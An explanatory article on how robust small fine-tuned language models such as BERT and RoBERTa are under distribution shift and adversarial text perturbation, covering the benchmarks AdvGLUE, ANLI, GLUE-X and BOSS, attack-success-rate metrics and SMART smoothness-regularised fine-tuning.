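# Robustness of small fine-tuned language models under distribution shift and adversarial evaluation

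## What does it mean for a small fine-tuned language model to be robust?

Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers on inputs that differ from its training data. The text may come from a different source, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given reviews of kitchen appliances, which researchers call distribution shift. Or someone may write or alter the text to make the model err while people still agree on the right answer, which makes it an adversarial example. In *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) cover both cases by defining robustness as a model's accuracy on examples from a distribution $D'$ after it has been trained on examples from a different distribution $D$.

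Small models, with up to about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often do very well on in-distribution (ID) test data, which comes from the same source as the training data. They often do much worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from other sources. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports this pattern in detectors of machine-written text. An ordinary small model trained on one benchmark matches or beats purpose-built detectors on that benchmark, but its performance drops on others. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but scores on the benchmark left out of training stayed far below the ID level.

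### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the added layer

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most small models still follow. The model is a transformer, a network that represents each word by weighing the words around it, and it is trained in two stages.

In pretraining, the model learns from unlabelled text, which for BERT was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. It replaces most of the picked pieces with a blank marker, but leaves a tenth unchanged and swaps another tenth for random pieces. The blank marker never appears in fine-tuning, so a model trained to predict only at blanks would face a distribution shift. The unchanged and random pieces are meant to reduce that shift.

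Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. BERT puts a special marker at the front of every input, and the final vector at that position, $C$, stands for the whole text. If the vector has $H$ numbers and the task has $K$ labels, the only new part is a classification layer, a $K \times H$ matrix $W$, which turns the vector into one probability per label:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

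Training raises the probability of the correct label by adjusting all the model's weights, both pretrained and new. For a three-label task on the larger BERT, where $H$ is 1,024, the new layer has 3,072 weights, compared with 340 million pretrained ones. Training takes at most an hour on one Google Cloud TPU.

Fine-tuning takes little compute and works, but the loss rewards any cue that predicts the label in the training set, sound or not. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the presence of the word "cat" predicts that the two sentences contradict each other. A model that learns this cue gains accuracy on SNLI's test set, but the cue is useless on other data.

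BERT came in two sizes, 110 million and 340 million parameters. Facebook's *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) kept the larger model's architecture, with a bigger vocabulary that raised the count to 355 million, but pretrained it on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16 and made more passes over it. Microsoft's *DeBERTa* (He, Liu et al., 2020) also changed the architecture, giving each word one vector for its content and another for its position. Its large version has about 435 million parameters. Another version has 1.5 billion, which is past the limit for "small".

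All three are encoders, which process the whole input in both directions and produce vectors that a classifier uses to predict a label. The models behind chatbots are decoders, which generate each word from only the words before it. Encoders and decoders usually differ in size and training data as well, which makes them hard to compare. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) controls for these differences by training matched pairs, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that differ only in reading direction and training objective. The encoders were better at classification. On MNLI, an inference task, a 400-million-parameter encoder outperformed a 1-billion-parameter decoder even after the decoder had extra training at filling in hidden words.

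### Five tasks from GLUE

MNLI is one of nine English tasks in *GLUE*, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Five of the nine appear often in work on robustness, partly because a later adversarial benchmark, AdvGLUE, reuses them. The sizes below come from GLUE, but the examples are invented.

| Task | What the model decides | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
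| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "A film with charm to spare." → positive | 67,000 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | "How do I learn to swim?" / "What is the best way to learn swimming?" → duplicate | 364,000 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or leave it open? | "The committee met twice in May." / "The committee has never met." → contradiction | 393,000 |
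| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to a question? | "When did the bridge open?" / "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932." → yes | 105,000 |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second, yes or no? | "The firm moved its head office from Lyon to Paris." / "The firm has an office in Paris." → entailment | 2,500 |

The last three are all forms of natural language inference (NLI), but MNLI has 157 times as many training examples as RTE. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT-large was sometimes unstable on small training sets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on development data. A one-run comparison of two methods on RTE may therefore reflect luck. RTE accuracy also depends the most on pretraining. Among three models of similar size, development accuracy on MNLI is 86.6% for BERT-large, 90.2% for RoBERTa and 91.1% for DeBERTa-large. On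 RTE, it is 70.4%, 86.6% and 88.3%, respectively.

MNLI has a mild distribution shift built in. Half of its test data comes from the same genres as the training set, and half comes from different genres. BERT-large scores 86.7% on the same-genre half and 85.9% on the other. So a change of source need not lower accuracy much, and a test on "different" data can be easy.

On ordinary test sets, larger models can improve only a little on small ones. Weller and colleagues' encoders score 87.0% on MNLI with 68 million parameters, 91.3% with 400 million and 91.8% with a billion. People also still use older small models, and BERT's base version had 90 million downloads in March 2025. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) gives the practical reasons. On SST-2, fine-tuned BERT had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 94.42,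 while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large model prompted with instructions and a few examples, scored 94.41. A million requests cost about $8 with BERT and $600 with Claude, and the median response took 147 milliseconds with BERT and 1,109 with Claude. An organisation can also run BERT on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send private text elsewhere. On IMDb, a set of longer film reviews, Claude scored higher than RoBERTa, 96.48 to 94.84, but cost about sixty times as much.

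Newer models are now available on both sides of that comparison. A bigger limitation is that every test set came from the same source as the encoders' training data, which is the condition that makes a fine-tuned model look best.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define test data as in-distribution when inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ have the same joint distribution in training and testing, $P^{tr}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X,Y)$, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. They distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, from semantic shift, where the relationship between input and label changes. For example, "unpredictable from start to finish" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a car's steering, so a model that has learned the first meaning perfectly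 will get the second wrong. Most OOD tests for text are designed to measure covariate shift, in the hope that little semantic shift is mixed in.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, write OOD and adversarial robustness as two training objectives. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label. For OOD robustness the goal is

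$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D^{e}}\; \ell[f(x), y]$$

In words: pick a source of text $e$ from the set $Q$ of possible sources, draw an example from it, and make the loss small on average over all such draws. For adversarial robustness it is

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon}\; \ell[f(x+\delta), y]$$

In adversarial evaluation, the examples come from the original source, but an opponent alters each one with the change $\delta$, within a budget $\epsilon$, that most increases the model's loss. The model is robust if its loss stays small under these changes.

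A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its worst-case accuracy. Suppose each test sentence has twenty permitted rewordings and the model fails on exactly one of them. Its average accuracy over rewordings is 95%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Studies of adversarial inputs often report a worst-case measure called the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly answered inputs for which an alteration makes the model wrong.

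The adversarial formula comes from work on images, where $\delta$ can be a change in pixel values too slight to see. As Wang, Wang and Yang point out in their survey, changes to text are discrete and usually visible, so they must be required to preserve meaning instead. In practice, researchers either choose $\delta$ from a list of edits (typos, synonyms, an irrelevant extra sentence) or add it to the embeddings, the vectors by which the model represents words. Smoothness regularisation, a training penalty on changes in output when those vectors move slightly, uses the second method. A nearby point in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence, and only experiments can show whether stability under these small shifts carries over to real rewordings.

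The formula also keeps the label $y$ fixed while the input changes. The survey cites evidence that many supposedly harmless edits change the correct answer or leave human raters in disagreement about it. Some tests change the answer on purpose, for example with a small edit that turns "entailment" into "contradiction", so a model that keeps answering "entailment" is wrong.

### Three measures that can disagree

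The most direct measure is OOD accuracy, the share of right answers on the shifted test set. Another is the gap, ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists them as separate metrics. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a classifier that flips a coin has the same low accuracy on both test sets, so its gap is zero.

Effective robustness is an attempt to do better. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted ID against OOD accuracy for ordinary image classifiers and found that on most shifts the models fell close to a line. Better ID accuracy brought better OOD accuracy, predictably. So they asked how far a model lies above the line:

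$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f))$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. The line is straight on a logit scale, that is, in the logarithm of the odds of a right answer: $\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to the ordinary models.

Take an invented case in which the shift halves an ordinary model's odds ($w = 1$, $b = -\ln 2$). A model with 80% ID accuracy has odds of 4 to 1; the trend predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%, on the shifted data. Now compare three models, with all figures in percent or percentage points:

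| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 74 | 6 | 66.7 | +7.3 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 81.8 | −1.8 |
| C | 95 | 88 | 7 | 90.5 | −2.5 |

Model A has the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness, but also the lowest OOD accuracy. C is the better choice for classifying the shifted text because it gets 14 more inputs in every 100 right than A does. C also has a smaller gap than B but lower effective robustness, because an ordinary model's gap on this trend shrinks as its ID accuracy rises. At C's ID accuracy of 95%, the trend predicts a gap of 4.5 points, while C's gap is 7.

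Which of these measures is best depends on the purpose. OOD accuracy is useful for choosing a model to deploy, while effective robustness helps researchers check whether a method has added anything beyond general accuracy. Effective robustness can mislead even for that purpose, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied. On one set of video frames, image models with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for a standard architecture, meaning that adversarial training had lowered its OOD accuracy.

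### What "matching a larger model" can mean

A claim that a small model matches a large one may rest on either of two comparisons.

One kind of comparison gives the same fine-tuning to models that differ only in size, so it can show how size itself affects robustness. Liu, Kumar and colleagues did this with five BERT models, from 2 layers to 24. They fine-tuned each model on training sets of varying size, plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and compared the models at equal ID accuracy, which is another way to measure effective robustness.

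The other comparison is between a small fine-tuned model and a large model that is prompted without changing its weights for the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues compare DeBERTa-large with ChatGPT, which they list at 175 billion parameters, about four hundred times as many. The models differ in size, training data, architecture and how they learn what the task is, so the result can help a buyer choose between them but can't show which of those differences mattered.

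How a small model compares with a large one can depend on whether the large model is prompted or fine-tuned. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025), fine-tuning raised ID accuracy for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, but lowered their accuracy on challenging OOD inference sets by 5.13% and 10.95%, respectively, compared with prompting. On such sets, a small model would compare more favorably with the fine-tuned version than with the prompted one.

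Effective robustness suits the first comparison better than the second. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with ones trained on YFCC. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, and the ImageNet models did when YFCC was. A model scores lower on an ID test that does not match its training data, so the trend predicts lower OOD accuracy for it, and an unremarkable OOD score then appears to beat the prediction. The paper proposes predicting OOD accuracy from both ID tests together.

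It is even harder to say what counts as in-distribution data for a prompted language model. SST-2's test set is in-distribution for a model fine-tuned on SST-2, but a prompted model may or may not have seen that text in pretraining, and outsiders usually cannot find out. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore chose datasets from 2022 for their OOD tests. Plain OOD accuracy on recent data is the safer measure for comparing a fine-tuned model with a prompted one.

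## How are the tests built, and what do their scores measure?

Much of the evidence about small models under attack comes from two benchmarks, AdvGLUE and ANLI. Two others, GLUE-X and BOSS, test small models on text from new sources. None of the four is a random sample of difficult text, and the material in AdvGLUE, ANLI and BOSS was chosen partly because some existing model did badly on it. A score on those three therefore depends on that earlier model as well as on the model being tested.

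### AdvGLUE: attack, then filter

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a harder test set for each of the five GLUE tasks described above. Models still train on the ordinary GLUE data.

Adversarial GLUE uses 14 attack methods. Five change individual words by adding typos, swapping in near-synonyms, using substitutes suggested by a language model or a dictionary of meanings, or combining these changes. Of the five that change whole sentences, three rephrase them and two add irrelevant text, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true". The other four, which include part of ANLI, are collections of examples that people wrote or generated from handmade templates.

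An automatic attack needs a model to practise on, called a surrogate. The builders used three: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE. They altered sentences from GLUE's development sets until a surrogate gave a wrong answer, and then put each successful alteration through four filters:

1. It had to fool the other two surrogates as well (the transfer filter).
2. It had to stay close to the original. For word-level attacks, this meant changing at most 15% of the words.
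3. Five crowd workers labelled it, and at least four had to agree.
4. The label they agreed on had to be the original one.

The percentages in the table show what happened to the successful word-level attacks, averaged over the five methods. The test-set sizes in the second column cover all 14 methods.

| Task | Test examples | Did not transfer | Strayed too far | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
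|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 422 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| QNLI | 968 | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 304 | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| MNLI | 1,864 | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

The builders discarded about 90% of the examples or more. Two automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the examples before any worker saw them, and some of these may have been valid, since an alteration can be valid even if it fools BERT but not RoBERTa. The builders' abstract attributes the discards to attacks that changed the meaning of the text or misled people too, but that may not explain all of them. Workers rejected between 53% (SST-2) and 71% (MNLI) of the examples they did see. The attacks therefore still performed poorly, and an unfiltered adversarial test would count many correct or defensible answers as errors.

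AdvGLUE's human check left out examples with irrelevant additions and human-written examples, on the grounds that they were valid by design or that people had already checked them. These examples make up 35% of the benchmark and 41% of its MNLI part.

RTE scores are also imprecise because the test has only 304 examples. For a model that gets about half of them right, the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, compared with a little over 2 points for MNLI's 1,864 examples. RTE's real margin is probably wider, because some of its examples are variants of the same sentence pair, with only about 250 original pairs in total.

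The correct answer in RTE is "not entailment" for 181 of the 304 examples, so 50% is the wrong baseline. A program that always gave that answer would score 59.5%, and one that always answered "entailment" would score 40.46%. BERT-large also scores 40.46%, which may be a coincidence. The builders picked many of these examples because another copy of BERT had got them wrong, so a score this far below 50% doesn't mean that BERT is worse than random guessing at judging entailment in general.

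### ANLI: people against a model, in three rounds

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote the adversarial examples. A paid writer saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that had that relation to the passage. A model then labelled the pair, and the writer saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The development and test sets contain only pairs that the model mislabelled and that passed this check.

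After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and started again:

- In round 1 the target was a single BERT-large model trained on SNLI and MNLI.
- In round 2 it was a group of RoBERTa models, one picked at random for each attempt. Their training data also included the round 1 examples and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as inference.
- In round 3 it was another group of RoBERTa models, which had trained on the round 2 examples too. The passages, until then all from Wikipedia, now also came from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to articles.

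The writers adapted to the models they targeted. About 38% of a sample of round 1 examples depended on reasoning about numbers or dates, but under a fifth did in round 3. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that this is because a model trained on round 1's examples should get better at numbers, and writers end up using whatever kinds of reasoning the current model handles worst.

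BERT-large's accuracy on the round 1 test set is 0.0% because the set consists entirely of examples it got wrong. During collection, only 18% of the pairs that people wrote in round 1 were confirmed model errors, and in rounds 2 and 3 the figure was between 8% and 9%. These rates are a better guide to how easily people could fool each model than its score on such a test set.

### The handicap for models built on BERT or RoBERTa

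The results below, in percent, show that ANLI scores depend on the target, the model that the examples were written to fool, as well as on how hard the examples are. If only difficulty mattered, a better model would do better on all three rounds. The last three columns are for models trained on the same data, including all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet, another pretrained transformer, was never a target.

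| Round | Target | Target's own score | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 0.0 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 19.3 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 20.4 | 43.5 | 44.4 | 48.3 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 16 points in round 1, which targeted BERT, but by less than one point in rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa. On MNLI, whose examples weren't selected against either model, it leads by about 5 points. The later rounds are harder for every model, which could shrink the differences between them. But that wouldn't explain why XLNet overtakes RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3 after trailing it on MNLI and in round 1.

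The effect is larger before the models have trained on that round's data. The RoBERTa models that the writers were trying to fool scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT models with nearly the same training data scored 32.6% and 33.4%. The writers were not asked to fool BERT in those rounds, so its higher scores don't show that it is more robust.

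Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically, using 18 pretrained models and four ordinary datasets. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal vectors for the examples, then deleted the test examples that most of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until few easy examples were left, and then ran all 18 models on the remaining examples.

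Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with a large DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter used the same pretrained model. Some of the changes in ranking were noise, since all the models scored within about ten points of each other on the hardest sets. The filtering also favoured examples whose labels people disagreed about, so comparisons depended on the most disputed answers. On ANLI itself, the researchers found similar signs that the models used to build the test were at a disadvantage, though they cautioned that there were too few such datasets to be sure.

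AdvGLUE deals with disputed labels by requiring four of five workers to agree, but this rule doesn't address the choice of surrogates. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a model could top their leaderboard just by making different mistakes from the surrogates. In response, they point to ELECTRA, an encoder they never used as a surrogate. It averages 41.7% on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.2%, which they take as evidence that their examples expose weaknesses common to many models.

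The transfer filter probably does help, but ELECTRA's low average is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The average is low because ELECTRA does very badly on MNLI and RTE, but it matches RoBERTa on SST-2 and beats it on QNLI and QQP. Also, one model scoring below a surrogate doesn't show how much higher the surrogate would have scored on examples chosen without using that surrogate.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl argue for dropping this kind of selection. They agree that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy and full of shortcuts, but think researchers can fix this with ordinary test sets that cover the full range of the task, have consistent labels and contain enough examples to detect real differences between models. Such a test would not favour any model, but it would be less useful for finding rare failures,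 which is the purpose of an adversarial test.

Selecting test examples that BERT or RoBERTa gets wrong puts small models built on them at a disadvantage. This matters most when researchers compare such a model with a large prompted model, whose mistakes were not used to select the examples. It matters less when both models have the same base, as when researchers compare ordinary RoBERTa with RoBERTa fine-tuned by SMART, a smoothness-based method. Even then, a method that only changes which mistakes RoBERTa makes could score slightly higher on examples selected from ordinary RoBERTa's mistakes.

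### GLUE-X and BOSS: which new sources count?

There is no neutral way to decide how different the new data in an OOD test should be.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the GLUE training sets for eight tasks and tests models on 13 popular datasets from other domains with the same kinds of label. A model trained on SST-2's film-review sentences, for instance, is tested on full-length film reviews from IMDb and customer reviews from Yelp and Amazon. People also labelled the new data after seeing instructions and examples from the original data, as a model would. They averaged 81.3%, against 69.7% for the best model, a large ELECTRA. The human score shows that some of the models' errors come from data that is difficult or ambiguous for anyone.

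Labels of the same type can have different meanings in different datasets. GLUE-X tests RTE models on QQP and MRPC, which both ask whether two texts are paraphrases. But "the firm moved its head office to Paris" entails "the firm has an office in Paris" without being a paraphrase of it. Even a perfect entailment model would get this pair wrong if scored against the paraphrase label. Some of the accuracy lost on these tests may therefore come from a change in the task, the semantic shift described earlier.

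Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, had a different complaint about earlier tests: many of the shifts were too easy. Researchers had tended to choose datasets because they were popular. SST and IMDb were a common pair, but both consist of film reviews, and on a measure of similarity in meaning where 100 means identical, they scored 85. The new benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD ones, chosen by three rules:

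- The training data should be large and varied, so that a model has a fair chance to learn the task.
- The OOD datasets should come from different kinds of source and differ in meaning from the training data and from each other.
- Among the candidates from each source, the builders should prefer the one that lowers accuracy the most.

For sentiment analysis, the researchers started with seven datasets. They chose the Amazon reviews for training because that dataset was large and covered 29 kinds of product. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a 737-million-parameter model, on those reviews and tested it on all seven datasets.

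| Test set | Text | Labels | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy (%) | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 3 | 100 | 90.9 | training source |
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 86 | 95.6 | none |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 37 | 92.7 | none |
| Yelp | customer reviews | 3 | 49 | 89.3 | none |
| SST | film-review sentences | 3 | 34 | 75.2 | OOD test |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 25 | 49.9 | OOD test |
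| DynaSent | sentences written or chosen to be hard | 3 | 57 | 47.4 | OOD test |

A model trained on product reviews scored higher on IMDb's film reviews than on product reviews, so IMDb could hardly reveal a problem with robustness. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested 19 fine-tuned models and found more shifts that posed little difficulty. On 14 pairings of training and OOD data, all from published research, at least one model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. They considered these shifts already solved, and two of GLUE-X's three tests for MNLI are among them (SNLI and the different-genre half of MNLI's own test data).

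The table also shows the limits of BOSS's approach. IMDb and DSC have no neutral reviews, which probably makes them easier than the other sets whatever their source. DynaSent is closer in meaning to Amazon than IMDb is, yet it's the hardest of the seven, probably because its makers looked for difficult sentences and had people write new ones to fool a model. BOSS's three OOD sets for NLI are ANLI, ContractNLI (which uses legal contracts) and WANLI (for which GPT-3 generated examples modelled on difficult patterns in MNLI). So a BOSS average mixes a change of source with deliberate attack, and because the builders preferred datasets that lowered accuracy, it tends to overstate the damage from an ordinary change of source. GLUE-X is a better guide to typical shifts if one looks at its individual datasets and not only the average.

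### Attack success rate

Many studies don't use a fixed adversarial test set. They run an attack on each model separately and report the attack success rate (ASR). Let $C$ be the set of inputs that the model $f$ answers correctly, $x'$ the altered version of input $x$, and $y(x)$ the true label. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y(x)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since the attack leaves alone any input that the model already gets wrong, the same number follows from accuracy before and after the attack:

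$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack reverses, so it doesn't measure how accurate the model was before the attack. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) ran TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, against the smaller BERT on 100 sentences from SST-2. BERT got 48 right, and the attack reversed 45 of those. Accuracy fell from 48% to 3%, and the ASR was 45/48, or 93.75%.

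SST-2 has two labels, so this BERT model's 48% accuracy is about what guessing would give. A properly fine-tuned BERT gets well over 90%. This one had learned little about the task that the attack could disrupt, so the result is almost no evidence that BERT is fragile as people normally use it.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that TextFooler lowered a BERT model's accuracy from 78% to 26% on a different classification task, an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.7%. This model lost more accuracy than the other one, 52 points against 45, but its ASR is much lower because it had more correct answers before the attack. Readers therefore need the accuracy before and after the attack as well as the ASR.

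Gidatkar and colleagues also report an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for RoBERTa and call the model remarkably resilient. This result comes from a different attack on a different task, question answering, with only 20 inputs. RoBERTa answered 7 of them correctly, so the claim rests on seven failed attacks. An attack with a one-in-three chance of success would fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time. Their summary table gives RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean even fewer attacks.

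Denominators also cause confusion. Gidatkar and colleagues give two formulas for ASR. The one they use for their results divides by the number of correctly answered inputs. The other divides by the size of the whole test set, which would make the ASR for the same 45 successes 45%.

### Which successes should count?

The standard formula also counts alterations that change the correct answer, which AdvGLUE's crowd workers found to be common. Gupta and colleagues build a check for this into the measure itself and add another condition: the attack must get past a detector, a separate model that tries to recognise altered text. With $d(x')$ for the detector's verdict, their corrected rate is

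$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y(x),\;\; y(x') = y(x),\;\; d(x') = \text{real}\big]$$

The rate counts only cases where the model is wrong, the right answer hasn't changed, and the detector classifies the text as genuine. A detector that rejected everything would bring the rate to zero, so the paper also reports how often the detector rejects unaltered text, which was 6.6% of the time on MNLI.

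They tried five attacks on their 19 fine-tuned models, using 100 examples each from MNLI and AG News, a news-topic dataset. The most striking case is GPT2-XL, a decoder with 1.6 billion parameters. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against it was 94.9% by the usual formula but 6% by the corrected one.

The two extra conditions measure different things, so the 6% doesn't show that GPT2-XL is robust. For TextFooler and two of the other attacks, about 40% of alterations changed the correct answer. If that held for GPT2-XL, excluding those cases would lower the rate from 94.9% to no less than about 55%. The detector would account for the rest of the fall, which is more than half of it. The researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's own output, and the attack was not adapted to evade it. The 6% therefore describes a classifier protected by a detector trained on this particular attack,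 against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The detector did less well against attacks it hadn't trained on, and one of the five, BAE, evaded it fairly often.

The condition on the true label is the more useful of the two for judging the classifier alone, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide the right label for thousands of altered texts. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 for this and estimated that it was wrong 10% to 20% of the time. One of them also labelled a sample by hand and found 35% of the TextFooler MNLI examples too garbled or ambiguous to label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 80% of the rest.

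Errors of that size make the exact figure of 6% unreliable, but they are too small to explain the fall. Even if GPT-4 mislabelled 20% of the examples, and all of those were valid attacks it had missed, the corrected rate would be only about 26%.

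## How does smoothness-inducing fine-tuning work?

Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training sentences but doesn't constrain the model's output on inputs very close to them. The loss is the same whether or not a tiny change in a sentence's embeddings would reduce the model's confidence in the right label from 0.9 to 0.6. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) changes the loss to penalize such shifts.

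SMART is designed to reduce overfitting. A model with hundreds of millions of weights can fit a few thousand labelled examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. SMART penalizes the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input and discourages rapid changes in its predictions during training. It needs no extra data and doesn't change the architecture, so the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

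### The smoothness penalty

With $\theta$ for all the model's weights, SMART minimises

$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda_s \mathcal{R}_s(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual task loss, $\mathcal{R}_s$ is the penalty and $\lambda_s$ is its weight. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_s(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell_s\big(f(\tilde{x}_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

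Here $x_i$ stands for the embeddings of training text $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ for any point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of them. Training penalizes the largest difference between the model's output on the text itself and its output at any such point.

The set of nearby points is called a ball, but it is shaped like a box because the limit applies to each number in the embeddings separately. Jiang and colleagues chose this limit because it works for sentences of any length. With straight-line distance, the right radius depends on how many numbers the embeddings contain, which grows with sentence length.

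For classification, $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, but the result depends on which set comes first. The symmetrised version adds the two directions:

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Suppose a sentiment model gives a positive review the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), with the right label first. Its task loss is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105. If the worst nearby point gives (0.8, 0.2), the two directions of the divergence are

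$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037, \qquad 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044$$

and the penalty is their sum, about 0.081. The table adds a larger movement and shows the total loss at two of the weights that the paper uses.

| Worst nearby prediction | Penalty | Total loss, $\lambda_s = 1$ | Total loss, $\lambda_s = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), no change | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
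| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.081 | 0.186 | 0.511 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.538 | 0.643 | 2.793 |

Tripling the movement raises the penalty more than sixfold. At a weight of 1, the penalty is slightly below the task loss for the smaller movement and about five times the task loss for the larger one, even though the model still picks the right label in every row.

The smoothness penalty does not depend on the true label. It is zero for a model that makes the same prediction everywhere in the box, even if that prediction gives the right label a probability of only 0.1. It is also zero for a model that gives the same answer to every input. Only the task loss penalizes these models for wrong predictions.

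The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the predicted label changes. A fall in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the answer but gives a penalty of 0.040, about half the penalty for a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which leaves the answer unchanged. So the penalty measures the stability of the probabilities, which is related to robustness but distinct from it.

### Virtual adversarial training

The penalty comes from work on images. Adversarial training usually trains a model on the altered inputs that most increase its loss on the true label. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) replaced the true label with the model's own prediction on the unchanged input. The method is named after this "virtual" label.

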